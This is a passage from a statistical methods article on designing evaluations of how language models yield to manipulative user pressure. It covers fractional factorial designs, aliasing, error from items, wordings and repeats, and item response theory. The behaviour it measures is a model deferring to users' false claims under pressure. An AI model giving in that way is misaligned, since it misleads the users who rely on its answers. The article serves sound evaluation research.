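The evaluator also has to choose which half to run by setting the product of the five factors to +1 or −1. The +1 half combines the truth-oriented prompt with one or three pressures and the appeasing prompt with none, two or four. It therefore leaves out the baseline, which is the truth-oriented prompt with no pressures. The −1 half includes the baseline but leaves out the appeasing prompt with all four pressures, which is plausibly the worst condition. The halves are equally good in theory, since the estimated effects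 predict the missing conditions. But an evaluator who wants to report an observed baseline should run the −1 half or add the baseline to the +1 half.

### Eight conditions, and what they would do to Qwen3-Max

A quarter fraction halves the bill again. One way to build it is to write out the eight combinations of S, D1 and D2 and set D3 = S·D1 and D4 = S·D2:

| Condition | S | D1 | D2 | D3 = S·D1 | D4 = S·D2 |
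|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + |

The two equations give the words S·D1·D3 and S·D2·D4, and their product gives a third:

1 = S·D1·D3 = S·D2·D4 = D1·D2·D3·D4.

The shortest words have three letters, so the resolution is III. Multiplying the defining relation by D4 shows that the main effect of reality denial (D4) is aliased with S×D2, the amount by which the system prompt changes the effect of derogation. Likewise, D3 is aliased with S×D1, D2 with S×D4, and D1 with S×D3.

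Because An and colleagues published coefficients from the complete grid, anyone can work out what this fraction would have reported. Here is the calculation for deference in Qwen3-Max:

| Factor | Complete grid | Interaction mixed in | Quarter fraction | Opposite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, directive control | −0.2744 | S×D3: +0.0075 | −0.2669 | −0.2819 |
| D2, personal derogation | −0.1561 | S×D4: −0.5655 | −0.7216 | +0.4094 |
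| D3, conditional approval | +0.3707 | S×D1: −0.3158 | +0.0549 | +0.6865 |
| D4, reality denial | +0.2470 | S×D2: −0.2718 | −0.0248 | +0.5188 |

In the complete grid, reality denial raises the odds of deference by 64% on average, but in the quarter fraction it would appear to have no effect. Conditional approval, which doubles the odds in the complete grid, would appear to raise them by about 12%. The worst error is for derogation (insulting the model), which has no significant effect in the complete grid but would appear to have the strongest effect of all five factors in the quarter fraction, cutting the odds of deference by three quarters.

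Asking more questions would not reduce the error, because it comes from the choice of conditions. The evaluator would not see the error in the data either. The eight conditions leave two spare columns, which pick up interactions between pairs of pressures. An and colleagues' regression has no terms for these interactions, so the calculation treats them as zero, and both spare columns would come out near zero. The evaluator could easily take that as evidence that interactions are small in general.

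The same eight conditions would have worked well for Qwen3-32B. In that model, the interactions with the system prompt are so small that no main effect estimate would have shifted by more than 0.04, and the estimate for reality denial would have been +0.6298 instead of +0.6272. So a design that works well on one model can fail badly on another, even one from the same developer.

The choice of equations matters as well as the number of conditions. In the fraction above, the system prompt appears in both three-letter words, so its interactions bias the estimates of all four pressures. Setting D2 = S·D1 and D4 = D1·D3 puts it in only one of them. The same arithmetic then gives correct estimates for conditional approval (+0.3707) and reality denial (+0.2470), though directive control and derogation are still wrong, at −0.5462 and −0.4719. The two spare columns estimate S×D3 and S×D4, from which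 the evaluator would learn that the system prompt reverses the effect of reality denial. Every quarter fraction of five factors that keeps the main effects separate has two three-letter words, but an evaluator who expects one factor to interact with all the others can keep it out of one of those words.

### The opposite fraction

Reversing the sign of both original equations, so that D3 = −S·D1 and D4 = −S·D2, gives eight new conditions, which here are the same eight user messages as before, each under the other system prompt. The interactions now enter with the opposite sign, so the estimate for reality denial is 0.2470 + 0.2718 = +0.5188. This is as wrong as the first estimate, −0.0248, but the average of the two is +0.2470, the figure from the complete grid. Subtracting the second estimate from the first and halving the result gives the interaction, −0.2718.

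Together the two quarters make a 16-condition, resolution IV design whose only remaining defining word is D1·D2·D3·D4. Neither the main effects nor the interactions with the system prompt are aliased with other two-factor interactions, but the interactions between pressures are aliased with each other in pairs. Adding the opposite quarter suits an evaluator who has already run eight conditions and doubts the result. An evaluator who can run 16 conditions from the start should use the resolution V half instead.

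Box and Hunter give an industrial example of such a doubt. A new chemical plant took far too long to filter its product, so the staff tested seven suspected causes in eight runs. The three largest estimates suggested that filtration took less time with well water instead of reservoir water (−10.9 minutes), a higher filtration temperature (−16.6) and slower addition of caustic soda (−22.8). The staff then did eight more runs with every setting switched, and the combined estimate for temperature shrank to −0.4. The apparent temperature effect was most likely an interaction between the water supply and the caustic soda. Well water shortened filtration from 65 to 43 minutes when the caustic soda was added slowly, but lengthened it from 69 to 78 minutes when the soda was added fast.

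Even the 16 runs could not prove this, because two other interactions shared the same column. The staff settled the matter by running the plant with well water and slow addition, leaving everything else unchanged. Filtration took about 40 minutes. An evaluator can also run a suspicious combination of manipulations directly, which usually costs much less than a larger design.

Running fractions in sequence carries the risk that something changes between batches, such as a company updating its model. If the update only shifts the average rate of deference, the main effect estimates are unaffected, because each factor is on in half of each batch. But if it changes how the model responds to pressure, the two batches no longer estimate the same effects, so the cancellation fails.

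### Different fractions for different items

The evaluator can run different fractions on different items instead of running them one after another on the same items. Choosing the signs of the two equations independently gives four quarter fractions, which together contain all 32 conditions. The evaluator can divide 1,000 items among them at random, 250 to each. Each item is then tested under eight conditions, and each condition is tested on 250 items. With one answer per item under each condition, this takes 8,000 calls, the same number as a single quarter fraction run on all 1,000 items. Running all 32 conditions on every item would take 32,000.

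S×D2 is no longer aliased with reality denial across the full dataset. It adds to the estimate for reality denial in half the items and subtracts from it in the other half, so it cancels from the average. A single regression on all the data can estimate every main effect and two-factor interaction. The evaluator therefore has little reason to run one quarter fraction throughout, unless there is some practical need to use the same prompts on every item.

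Field trials have long used this technique under the name *confounding*. In a field trial, a *block* is a group of neighbouring plots with similar soil, and comparisons within a block are more precise than comparisons between blocks. When a block is too small for all the treatments, the experimenter has to choose which effects to leave mixed up with the differences between blocks. Here each item is a block with room for eight conditions. Three effects, S·D1·D3, S·D2·D4 and D1·D2·D3·D4, are constant within every item, so the evaluator can learn about them only by comparing different items. Yates lists this same pattern as the least that an experimenter must give up with five factors in blocks of eight. Kempthorne's *A Simple Approach to Confounding and Fractional Replication in Factorial Experiments* (1947) treats dividing an experiment into blocks and running only a fraction of it as two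 aspects of one process.

The aliases cancel only in the average over items, not for any single item, so this design is a poor way to find the particular questions on which a threat works. Also, if reality denial affects some items more than others, the four groups will differ in their average response to it, and part of that difference will enter the estimate of S×D2. Random assignment prevents a consistent bias, but interactions will appear significant too often if the test ignores this variation, as Yates points out for fertilisers that work better in some blocks than in others. He checked past field trials and found almost no sign of such variation, but test questions are probably less alike than parts of the same field.

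Yates describes a way to run five two-level factors in even smaller blocks of four, varying which interactions are confounded with blocks so that each two-factor interaction loses only a fifth of its information. An evaluator could therefore ask each item under four of the 32 conditions. Aliasing within each item would be heavier, though, with some factors always switching on and off together.

### Incomplete blocks, Latin squares and school tests

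All these designs give up information about chosen interactions to protect the main effects. Sometimes the evaluator instead wants to compare individual conditions, for instance to find the worst of the 32. Four fixed quarters are awkward for this because two conditions from different quarters are never run on the same item, so any comparison between them includes the difference between two groups of items.

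Yates proposed an alternative for experiments whose blocks are naturally limited in size, such as pairs of identical twins. In this design, now called a *balanced incomplete block design*, every treatment appears equally often, and every pair of treatments appears together in the same number of blocks. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) note in *TCARD* that exact balance is possible only for some combinations of treatment count, block size and number of blocks. With hundreds of items, though, an evaluator can come close to balance by drawing eight conditions at random for each item.

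A *Latin square* handles factors with more than two settings. For example, four pressures, four languages and four subjects make 64 combinations. A Latin square uses 16 of them, laid out in a table with a row for each language and a column for each subject, so that each pressure appears once in every row and once in every column. The average for each pressure then covers every language and subject equally. But as in a resolution III fraction, each average mixes the pressure's main effect with parts of the interactions. Yates warns of this problem in similar squares used for cotton-spinning experiments.

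Software researchers face a similar problem when they run experiments on people. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha (2024) note in *Addressing combinatorial experiments and scarcity of subjects* that five two-level factors make 32 combinations, so 100 participants leave only about three for each. They propose giving each participant different combinations on different pieces of code. They also have to balance the order of the tasks, because people learn as they go. An evaluator can skip that step if each call to the model starts with an empty conversation, because nothing carries over from the previous prompt.

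Large school assessments use the idea under the name *matrix sampling*. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress has far more questions than a pupil could answer in one sitting, so each pupil gets a booklet with a small part of them, and the booklets together cover the whole set. The results describe a state or a country well, although no pupil answers enough questions for a reliable individual score. In a manipulation test, the items correspond to the pupils and the conditions to the questions.

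### What the theory assumes

One of the two assumptions behind fractional designs is *effect sparsity*, meaning that only a few factors drive the result. A design of resolution R contains a complete grid in any R − 1 of its factors. The quarter fraction has resolution III, so it contains a complete two-by-two grid, run twice, in whichever two factors turn out to matter. This design suits the open Qwen3 models, which respond mainly to two factors, better than GPT-5, which responds to all five.

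The other assumption is that interactions between three or more factors are small. Box and Hunter justify it by smoothness and similarity. A chemical yield should change gradually with temperature, and two solvents that behave in roughly the same way should respond alike to other changes. They say to assume this tentatively and check it as the data come in. The argument from smoothness is weak for prompts, because a sentence that is either included or left out has no intermediate values. Similarity is more plausible for some manipulations, such as the derogation and conditional approval texts, which both tell the model that it will look incompetent or useless if it doesn't comply.

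Rates near 0% or 100% can create large high-order interactions that come only from the choice of scale. Suppose the odds that a model gives in are 1 to 100, and each of three pressures multiplies them by ten. The model then gives in 1% of the time with no pressure, 9% with one, 50% with two and 91% with all three. In log-odds there is no interaction. In percentage points, two pressures together add 33 points more than the sum of their separate effects when the third pressure is off, and nothing extra when it is on. In a half fraction, this 33-point three-factor interaction would bias the estimate of some two-factor interaction.

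Analysing log-odds removes this problem, but a few answers can change the log-odds a lot when the model rarely gives in. If it gives in on 1 of 250 items in one condition and 3 of 250 in another, the log-odds differ by 1.1 because of two answers. If it never gives in, the log-odds are minus infinity. This sensitivity distorts estimates more in a fraction than in the complete grid, because each of the fraction's eight conditions has an eighth of the weight in every estimate, while each condition in the complete grid has a thirty-second. A pilot run on a few dozen items can show whether the rates are in a range where the design will work.

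Contradictory instructions are harder to deal with. An and colleagues' truth-oriented system prompt tells the model to correct the user's false assumptions, while their reality denial text tells it to answer as if the user's description were correct. The model can't obey both, so their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Which one it follows may then depend on a third factor. Directive control, an instruction to do exactly as the user says, could plausibly make the model follow the reality denial text. That would be a three-factor interaction, S·D1·D4, which is aliased with D2×D3 in the half fraction, so the evaluator would wrongly report that derogation and conditional approval reinforce each other.

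An evaluator can usually spot such conflicts by reading the assembled prompts before running anything. If a conflict is unavoidable, it is safest to run every combination of the factors involved and use fractions only for the rest. Here that means all eight combinations of S, D1 and D4, each with several settings of the other two pressures, D2 and D3. The half fraction already includes all eight, each with two settings of D2 and D3, but it can't show whether the third factor or the other two pressures caused a difference. Running the other half on some of the items would show which did.

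## The theory of error across questions, wordings and repeated answers

The choice of conditions determines which effects an evaluator can tell apart. How precisely the evaluator can estimate those effects depends on the number of items, wordings and repeats. An extra thousand calls can improve precision a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether they are used for more items, wordings or repeats.

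### Variation between items and within an item

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. Each item has a true rate x, the share of right answers the model would give if the evaluator could repeat the question forever. Scores vary because items have different true rates and because any single answer is partly luck. By the law of total variance, these two parts add. With N items and R answers to each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

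(Var(x) + W/R) / N

Here Var(x) is the variance of the true rates between items, and W is the average variance of the answers within an item. For right-or-wrong scoring, the variance within an item is x(1−x). Repeats reduce only the term containing W, while extra items reduce both terms.

Miller works through a case in which the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Var(x) is then 1/12, and the average of x(1−x) is 1/6. With one answer per item the two parts sum to 1/4, and with two answers they sum to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, a third less. Even unlimited repeats leave the 1/12, so they can never cut the variance by more than two thirds. But asking every item twice costs as much as doubling the number of items, which would do more:

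| Answers per item | Variance × N | Reduction | Reduction if the same calls go to new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | |
| 2 | 1/6 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 1/9 | 56% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 67% | 100% |

With 4,000 calls, asking 1,000 items four times each gives a standard error of 1.1 points, while asking 4,000 items once each gives 0.8. Repeats make sense when the evaluator has run out of items, when good items are expensive to write, or when the evaluator wants to study individual items.

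The evaluator also has to check that repeats are fresh answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of judge models, reports that the service relaying the calls had stored earlier responses and at first returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated cells. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that W was zero.

For multiple-choice questions that a model answers immediately, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the right option. This gives x directly and removes W, as unlimited repeats would. This method doesn't work for models that reason first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

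### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so repeats become nearly identical and W almost vanishes. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W, because the variance may move from within items to between them.

In his true/false example, the true rates at temperature 1 are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model is always right on items with a rate above one half and always wrong on the rest, so Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. An evaluator who collects one answer per item gains nothing, because the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. An evaluator who collects many is worse off, because repeats can't reduce Var(x), which has tripled. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the rates are instead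 spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the model is right two thirds of the time at temperature 1 and three quarters of the time at temperature 0.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that the same thing can happen between wordings. Suppose that at temperature 1, one wording of a threat changes a model's answer 70% of the time and another changes it 30% of the time. For the same model, these rates become about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.2, and 100% and 0% at temperature 0. The average stays at 50%, but the share of the variance due to wording rises from 16% to 100%. An evaluator who tested only one of these wordings at temperature 0 would get the same result every time and estimate the average as 100% or 0% instead of 50%. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in a real judge model. As the temperature fell, its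 variation between wordings rose nearly fivefold and its repeated answers to the same wording became almost identical.

### The same item with and without the manipulation

Susceptibility is a difference between two scores on the same items, which makes it possible to remove much of the error. Let x₀ be an item's true rate without the manipulation, x₁ its true rate with it, and d = x₁ − x₀ the true effect on that item. The average of the observed differences has variance

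(Var(d) + W₀/R + W₁/R) / N

An item that is hard in both conditions lowers both scores equally, so its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving only the variation in the effect and the sampling noise. Miller uses this *paired* analysis to compare two models and writes the variance of the difference, Var(d), as Var(x₀) + Var(x₁) − 2Cov(x₀, x₁). Pairing reduces the variance more when the same items are hard in both conditions.

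In the earlier example of 1,000 items, a threat turns 170 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Each item's difference is −1, 0 or +1, and the variance of these differences is 0.19 − 0.15² = 0.1675, so the standard error of the change in accuracy is 1.3 points. If accuracy starts at 90%, treating the two scores as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 1.7 points. An unpaired test would need about two thirds more items to match the precision of the paired one.

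Pairing also makes repeats more useful, because it shrinks the part of the variance that repeats can't reduce. Suppose the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both conditions and have a correlation of 0.8. Then Var(d) is 1/30 and W₀ + W₁ is 1/3, so a second answer in each condition cuts the variance by 45%, compared with 33% without pairing. Doubling the number of items still cuts it slightly more, by 50%.

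To detect an average effect of size δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, Miller's formula requires

N = 7.85 × (Var(d) + W₀/R + W₁/R) / δ²

In the example, detecting a 3-point effect takes 3,198 items with one answer per condition, or 1,018 items with four. The second plan needs about a third as many items but 8,144 calls instead of 6,396.

Miller's example of this formula contains an arithmetic error. For two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 and no sampling noise, he gives the variance of the differences as 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The formula gives 1/12, which reduces the number to 727.

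### Answers to the same item form a cluster

All these formulas assume that the items are independent of each other. DROP, a reading test, breaks this assumption by asking about 16 questions on each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. *Clustered standard errors* allow for this by adding a term for every pair of answers in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

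Here n is the number of answers, s̄ is their average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different answers from the same cluster. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For DROP, Miller reports a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one.

When every cluster has m answers and any two answers in a cluster have correlation r, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r, a factor called the *design effect*. For DROP it is 3.05², or 9.3, so the test's 9,622 questions measure the average score about as precisely as 1,030 unrelated ones would. If the passages have equal numbers of questions, this design effect implies an r of about 0.54.

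The many conditions of one item are also a cluster, because a model will probably get an easy question right under most conditions. If the true rates of correct answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items and the conditions have no effect, the correlation r between answers to the same item is (1/12)/(1/4), or 1/3. For the average over a 32-condition grid, the design effect is then 1 + 31/3 = 11.3, so 32,000 answers on 1,000 items give about the same precision as 2,800 independent answers.

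Clustering affects the estimate of a single factor's effect differently, because the factor is on in half of each item's conditions and off in the other half. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that clustering can make a comparison more or less powerful, depending on how the two groups are spread over the clusters. The general formula in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* reduces to 1 + (m − 1)r when each cluster contains only one group and to 1 − r when every cluster is split evenly. With an r of 1/3, the naive standard error for a factor's effect would be too large.

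That holds only if the factor has the same effect on every item. In the 32-condition example, the naive standard error is about right if the true effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the real standard error is about 1.4 times the naive one. To avoid guessing, the evaluator can subtract each item's average score with the factor off from its average with the factor on, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by √N. For more complicated estimates, *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) uses a *clustered bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole items at random with all their answers and recalculates the result. If several items share a passage, the evaluator should draw whole passages.

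### Generalizability theory and the error from wordings

Clustering by item doesn't account for the error from using the same wording on every item. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, deals with several sources of error at once. A *G study* crosses the sources in a small experiment and estimates how much variance each contributes. A *D study* then uses these variance components to predict the error of untried designs.

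Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts this method to language models. Leaving out his terms for judges and temperature, the variance of an average over N items, V wordings and R repeats is

var(item)/N + var(wording)/V + var(item×wording)/(NV) + var(repeat)/(NVR)

Each variance component is divided by the number of independent draws of its source. There are N draws of items but only V draws of wordings, however many items share each wording. For susceptibility, the components describe the difference between the two conditions, so var(item) is Var(d) and var(repeat) is W₀ + W₁.

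Suppose that a threat's effect varies with a standard deviation of 20 points between items, 5 points between wordings and 10 points between item-wording combinations, and that the sampling noise again has a variance of 1/3. With one wording, the standard error is 5.4 points for 1,000 items and 5.0 for 10,000, and adding more items cannot bring it below 5. Dividing 1,000 items among four wordings, with one wording per item, gives a standard error of 3.2 points.

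An evaluator who tests only one wording can't detect this error from the data. The standard error calculated from the spread between items is 2.0 points for 1,000 items and 0.6 for 10,000. The resulting 95% intervals would contain the true effect of threats in general only about 53% and 19% of the time. Adding items makes the coverage worse because the interval narrows around the effect of that one wording.

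A judge model can cause the same problem. Anand shows that when a single judge scores everything, any tendency to favour particular models adds an error that more items can't reduce. In a paired test, the judge's strictness biases the average difference only if it changes between conditions, for example if the judge becomes more lenient when the user is threatening. Similarly, when an evaluator compares two models using the same wordings, the effect of an unusually strong wording cancels if it is equal for both models.

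The averages for different wordings differ partly by chance, so on a single item the raw variance between wordings overstates the true component by var(repeat)/R on average. Feng and colleagues correct for this by counting how often two answers to the same prompt disagree. For right-or-wrong answers, half the disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of var(repeat). In one of their comparisons, the correction changed which of two judge models appeared more sensitive to wording. The method needs at least two repeats per cell.

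### When wordings count as a random sample

The wording term belongs in the formula only if the wordings represent a larger set that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. Statisticians call wording a *random* factor in that case and a *fixed* factor otherwise. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* gives the example of research on syllogisms, where the aim is usually to learn about syllogisms in general, not just the ones in the study.

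A company testing its product's exact system prompt can treat that wording as fixed, and so can an evaluator studying one manipulative text that users copy from each other. The wording term then disappears, but the result applies only to that text. An evaluator who wants to say that threats in general lower accuracy needs to treat wordings as random. The type of pressure can remain fixed while its wordings are random, much as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) keeps the same two types of writing task but treats the tasks within each type as a sample.

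Researchers commit what psychologists call the *stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy* when they generalise beyond their materials without accounting for the variation between those materials. One common workaround is to run two analyses, each ignoring one source of variation. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that this doesn't keep false positives at the stated rate. The equivalent for a manipulation test would be to run one analysis by item and another by wording. The evaluator needs a single model that includes both sources of variation.

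Messing requires the wordings to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they all measure the same thing. They should not change the task, the content of the question, the answer format, the amount of reasoning or the scoring. A threat that also includes an instruction to answer in one word does not meet this requirement.

In practice, nobody draws wordings at random from a list of all possible threats. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark usually has one phrasing per question, and that the same people or process wrote them all, so the phrasings share a style and aren't independent draws. Generating more versions helps only if they cover more of the language real users would choose. Close paraphrases by one author will make var(wording) look too small.

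A handful of wordings also gives a poor estimate of how much the effect varies between wordings. With four wordings, if their effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of those effects runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. When wording is the main source of error, the 95% interval for the average effect across four wordings should extend about 3.2 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

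### Choosing between items, wordings and repeats

If items are free and every call costs the same, one answer per item and condition is the best choice for estimating an average effect. Repeats reduce only the last term of the formula, while new items reduce every term except the wording term. New wordings are also better than repeats, because asking an item once in each of two wordings, instead of twice in one, halves both wording terms and leaves the last term unchanged. Jo and Wilson likewise recommend at least three phrasings per question and advise against repeating each one.

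The balance changes when items cost money to write or check. Suppose that preparing an item costs c and asking it once in both conditions costs k. Minimising the paired variance for a fixed total cost gives

R = √[ (W₀ + W₁)/Var(d) × c/k ]

In the earlier example, the noise is ten times Var(d). If preparing an item costs five times as much as asking it once in both conditions, the best number of repeats is √50, or about seven. If the items already exist, c is zero and the evaluator should ask each one once.

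Psychologists face the same choice between recruiting more people and giving each person more trials. In simulations based on recorded reaction times, *How Many Participants?* found that power was generally highest with many participants, even if each completed only a few trials.

If the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of items, such as the tasks in a particular benchmark, covering them all removes the error from choosing items and leaves only the sampling noise. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score. But the evaluator can't know from single runs that they agree, and so has to report a wide interval. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a second run on 220 randomly chosen tasks. When the runs agree within every task, repeating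 a fixed share of tasks lets the width of the interval shrink in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

### Giving more calls to the noisiest items or conditions

An evaluator can also vary the number of answers from one item or condition to another. *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimises the variance of an average by giving each group of answers calls in proportion to its standard deviation:

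mᵢ = B × σᵢ / Σσⱼ

Here B is the total number of calls, mᵢ is the number of calls for group i, and σᵢ is that group's standard deviation. Since the standard deviations are unknown, Jo and Wilson propose asking every item a few times in a pilot to estimate each σᵢ, then using the formula to allocate the remaining calls.

The gains from optimal allocation are often small. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) shows that when two conditions are compared on separate samples, perfect allocation can at most halve the variance, and only when one condition has no variation. If a model is right 90% of the time without a threat and 50% with one, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, and the best allocation reduces the variance by only 6%.

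Applying Neyman's formula to standard deviations estimated from a small pilot can give a less precise result than an even split. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) finds that, for normally distributed outcomes and 20 pilot observations, this happens whenever one standard deviation is between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other. With 50 observations, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. Yamin proposes building a confidence interval for each standard deviation and applying the formula to the midpoints. The suggested pilot size is about n^(2/3), where n is the total number of calls, or 100 calls out of 1,000.

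Allocating calls to individual items based on a tiny pilot is especially risky. In a three-call pilot, an item with a true rate of 90% will produce three identical answers 73% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so Jo and Wilson's procedure gives it no more calls and usually leaves its score at 100%. If it gets seven more calls whenever the pilot answers differ, its estimated rate will average 95%. Items at 50% have no such bias, so a threat that moved items from 90% to 50% would appear to have an effect of 45 points instead of 40. The evaluator can prevent this by giving every item at least one call in the main round and estimating the effect from that round alone. Setting the allocation for large groups of items also greatly reduces the bias.

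*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) replaces the single pilot with continuous checks, repeating each item until its estimate is precise or stable enough. The method samples more cautiously when measured performance is close to zero, where a rare success matters most.

To keep the largest error on any single item as small as possible, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) allocates calls in proportion to each item's variance instead of its standard deviation, which makes σᵢ²/mᵢ equal for all items. For two items with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, the noisier one gets about 74% of the calls under this rule, compared with about 62% under Neyman's formula.

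## Item response theory and adaptive testing: the theory of choosing questions

Allocation rules set how often to ask each question, and *item response theory* (IRT) helps evaluators choose which questions to ask at all. IRT is a family of statistical models, developed for school and psychological tests, that predict each answer from a trait of the respondent and properties of the question. Evaluators can use it to skip uninformative questions and to predict answers in cells of the grid that nobody has run.

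### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, describes each respondent with one number and each item with another:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P is the probability that the respondent answers the item correctly, θ (theta) is the respondent's *trait*, and b is the item's *difficulty*. On an ordinary test, the trait is ability, and the respondents are people or language models. The log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b, so a respondent whose trait equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

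The *two-parameter model* adds the item's *discrimination*, a, which sets how steeply the probability rises with the trait:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Suppose a language model has an ability of 1 and an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. The log-odds of a correct answer are 1.5 × (1 − 0) = 1.5, so the probability is P = 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. With a discrimination of 0.5, P would be 62%. Low discrimination can be a sign of a faulty item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many such items had the wrong answer marked as correct. For multiple-choice questions, a three-parameter model adds a floor c for lucky guesses, so P = c + (1 − c) × (the two-parameter P). With c = 0.25, the 82% becomes 86%.

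The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every trait and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) places the zero at the average difficulty. This choice doesn't affect the difference between two traits, which is what a manipulation test measures.

### Fisher information

*Fisher information* measures how much one answer narrows down the respondent's trait. In the two-parameter model it is

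I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information from separate answers adds up, and the standard error of the estimated trait is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. If items have a discrimination of 1, one that the respondent gets right 50% of the time gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. One that the respondent gets right 95% of the time gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 units, so the first item gives about 5.3 times as much information. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes 45 items of the first kind or 234 of the second.

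The least predictable answer is the most informative because a probability near 50% responds most strongly to the trait θ. Raising θ by 0.1 moves the probability for one item from 50% to 52.5%, but for another from 95% to only 95.5%. High discrimination can make up for a poorly matched difficulty, since discrimination is squared in the information formula. A 95% item with a discrimination of 2.3 would be as informative as the 50% item.

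### The adaptive loop

An *adaptive test* uses this formula to choose each item according to the answers so far. In Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start from an estimated trait of 0, the middle of the scale, and ask an item of about that difficulty.
2. Update the estimate and its standard error after the answer.
3. Stop if the standard error has reached the target.
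4. Otherwise, calculate the information of every unused item at the current estimate, pick one of the five best at random, ask it, and return to step 2.

They also set a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. The random pick keeps the test from relying too much on one type of item. Hofmann and colleagues always choose the single most informative item and stop after a fixed number of items.

The update needs a prior assumption about the trait, since a single right answer would otherwise put the estimate at infinity. Suppose the items follow the Rasch model and the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After a right answer to an item of difficulty 0, the most probable trait value is 0.40. The next item has difficulty 0.40, and a wrong answer to it lowers the estimate to 0.07. The steps get smaller as answers accumulate.

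### Calibration data

The loop can't start until the evaluator knows the difficulty and discrimination of every item. Estimating them is called *calibration*, and it requires many other language models to answer every item in the bank. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models from a public leaderboard, and Li, Tang and colleagues used more than 3,000. Asking the same model again is no substitute, because repeats reduce noise but add no new respondents (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*).

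When items are calibrated on too few models, the ones that look best often do so by chance. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. They then split the models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Adding prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

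Calibrating ordinary benchmarks takes few new model calls because public leaderboards already record many models' answers, but those answers are to ordinary prompts. Calibrating 1,000 items under a single manipulation with 100 models would take 100,000 calls, compared with 64,000 for the 16-condition half fraction with the same items and four repeats.

### Conditions as respondents

An evaluator who is testing only one language model can avoid this cost by changing what counts as a respondent. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, treat each prompt template as a respondent. Applied to a manipulation test, the probability of a right answer to item j under condition i is

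P = logistic(θ_i − b_j)

where logistic(x) is short for 1/(1 + e^−x). The trait θ_i now describes the condition: it is the log-odds that the model gets an item of average difficulty right under condition i. The evaluator estimates all the parameters from the model's own answers, so no other models are needed.

With 32 conditions and 1,000 items, this still leaves 32 traits to estimate. The *linear logistic test model*, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, replaces them with a sum of effects. Fischer broke down the difficulty of items in this way, and, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, later *explanatory item response models* did the same for respondents. For a threat and a planted wrong answer, the trait is

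θ = θ₀ + e_T × T + e_W × W

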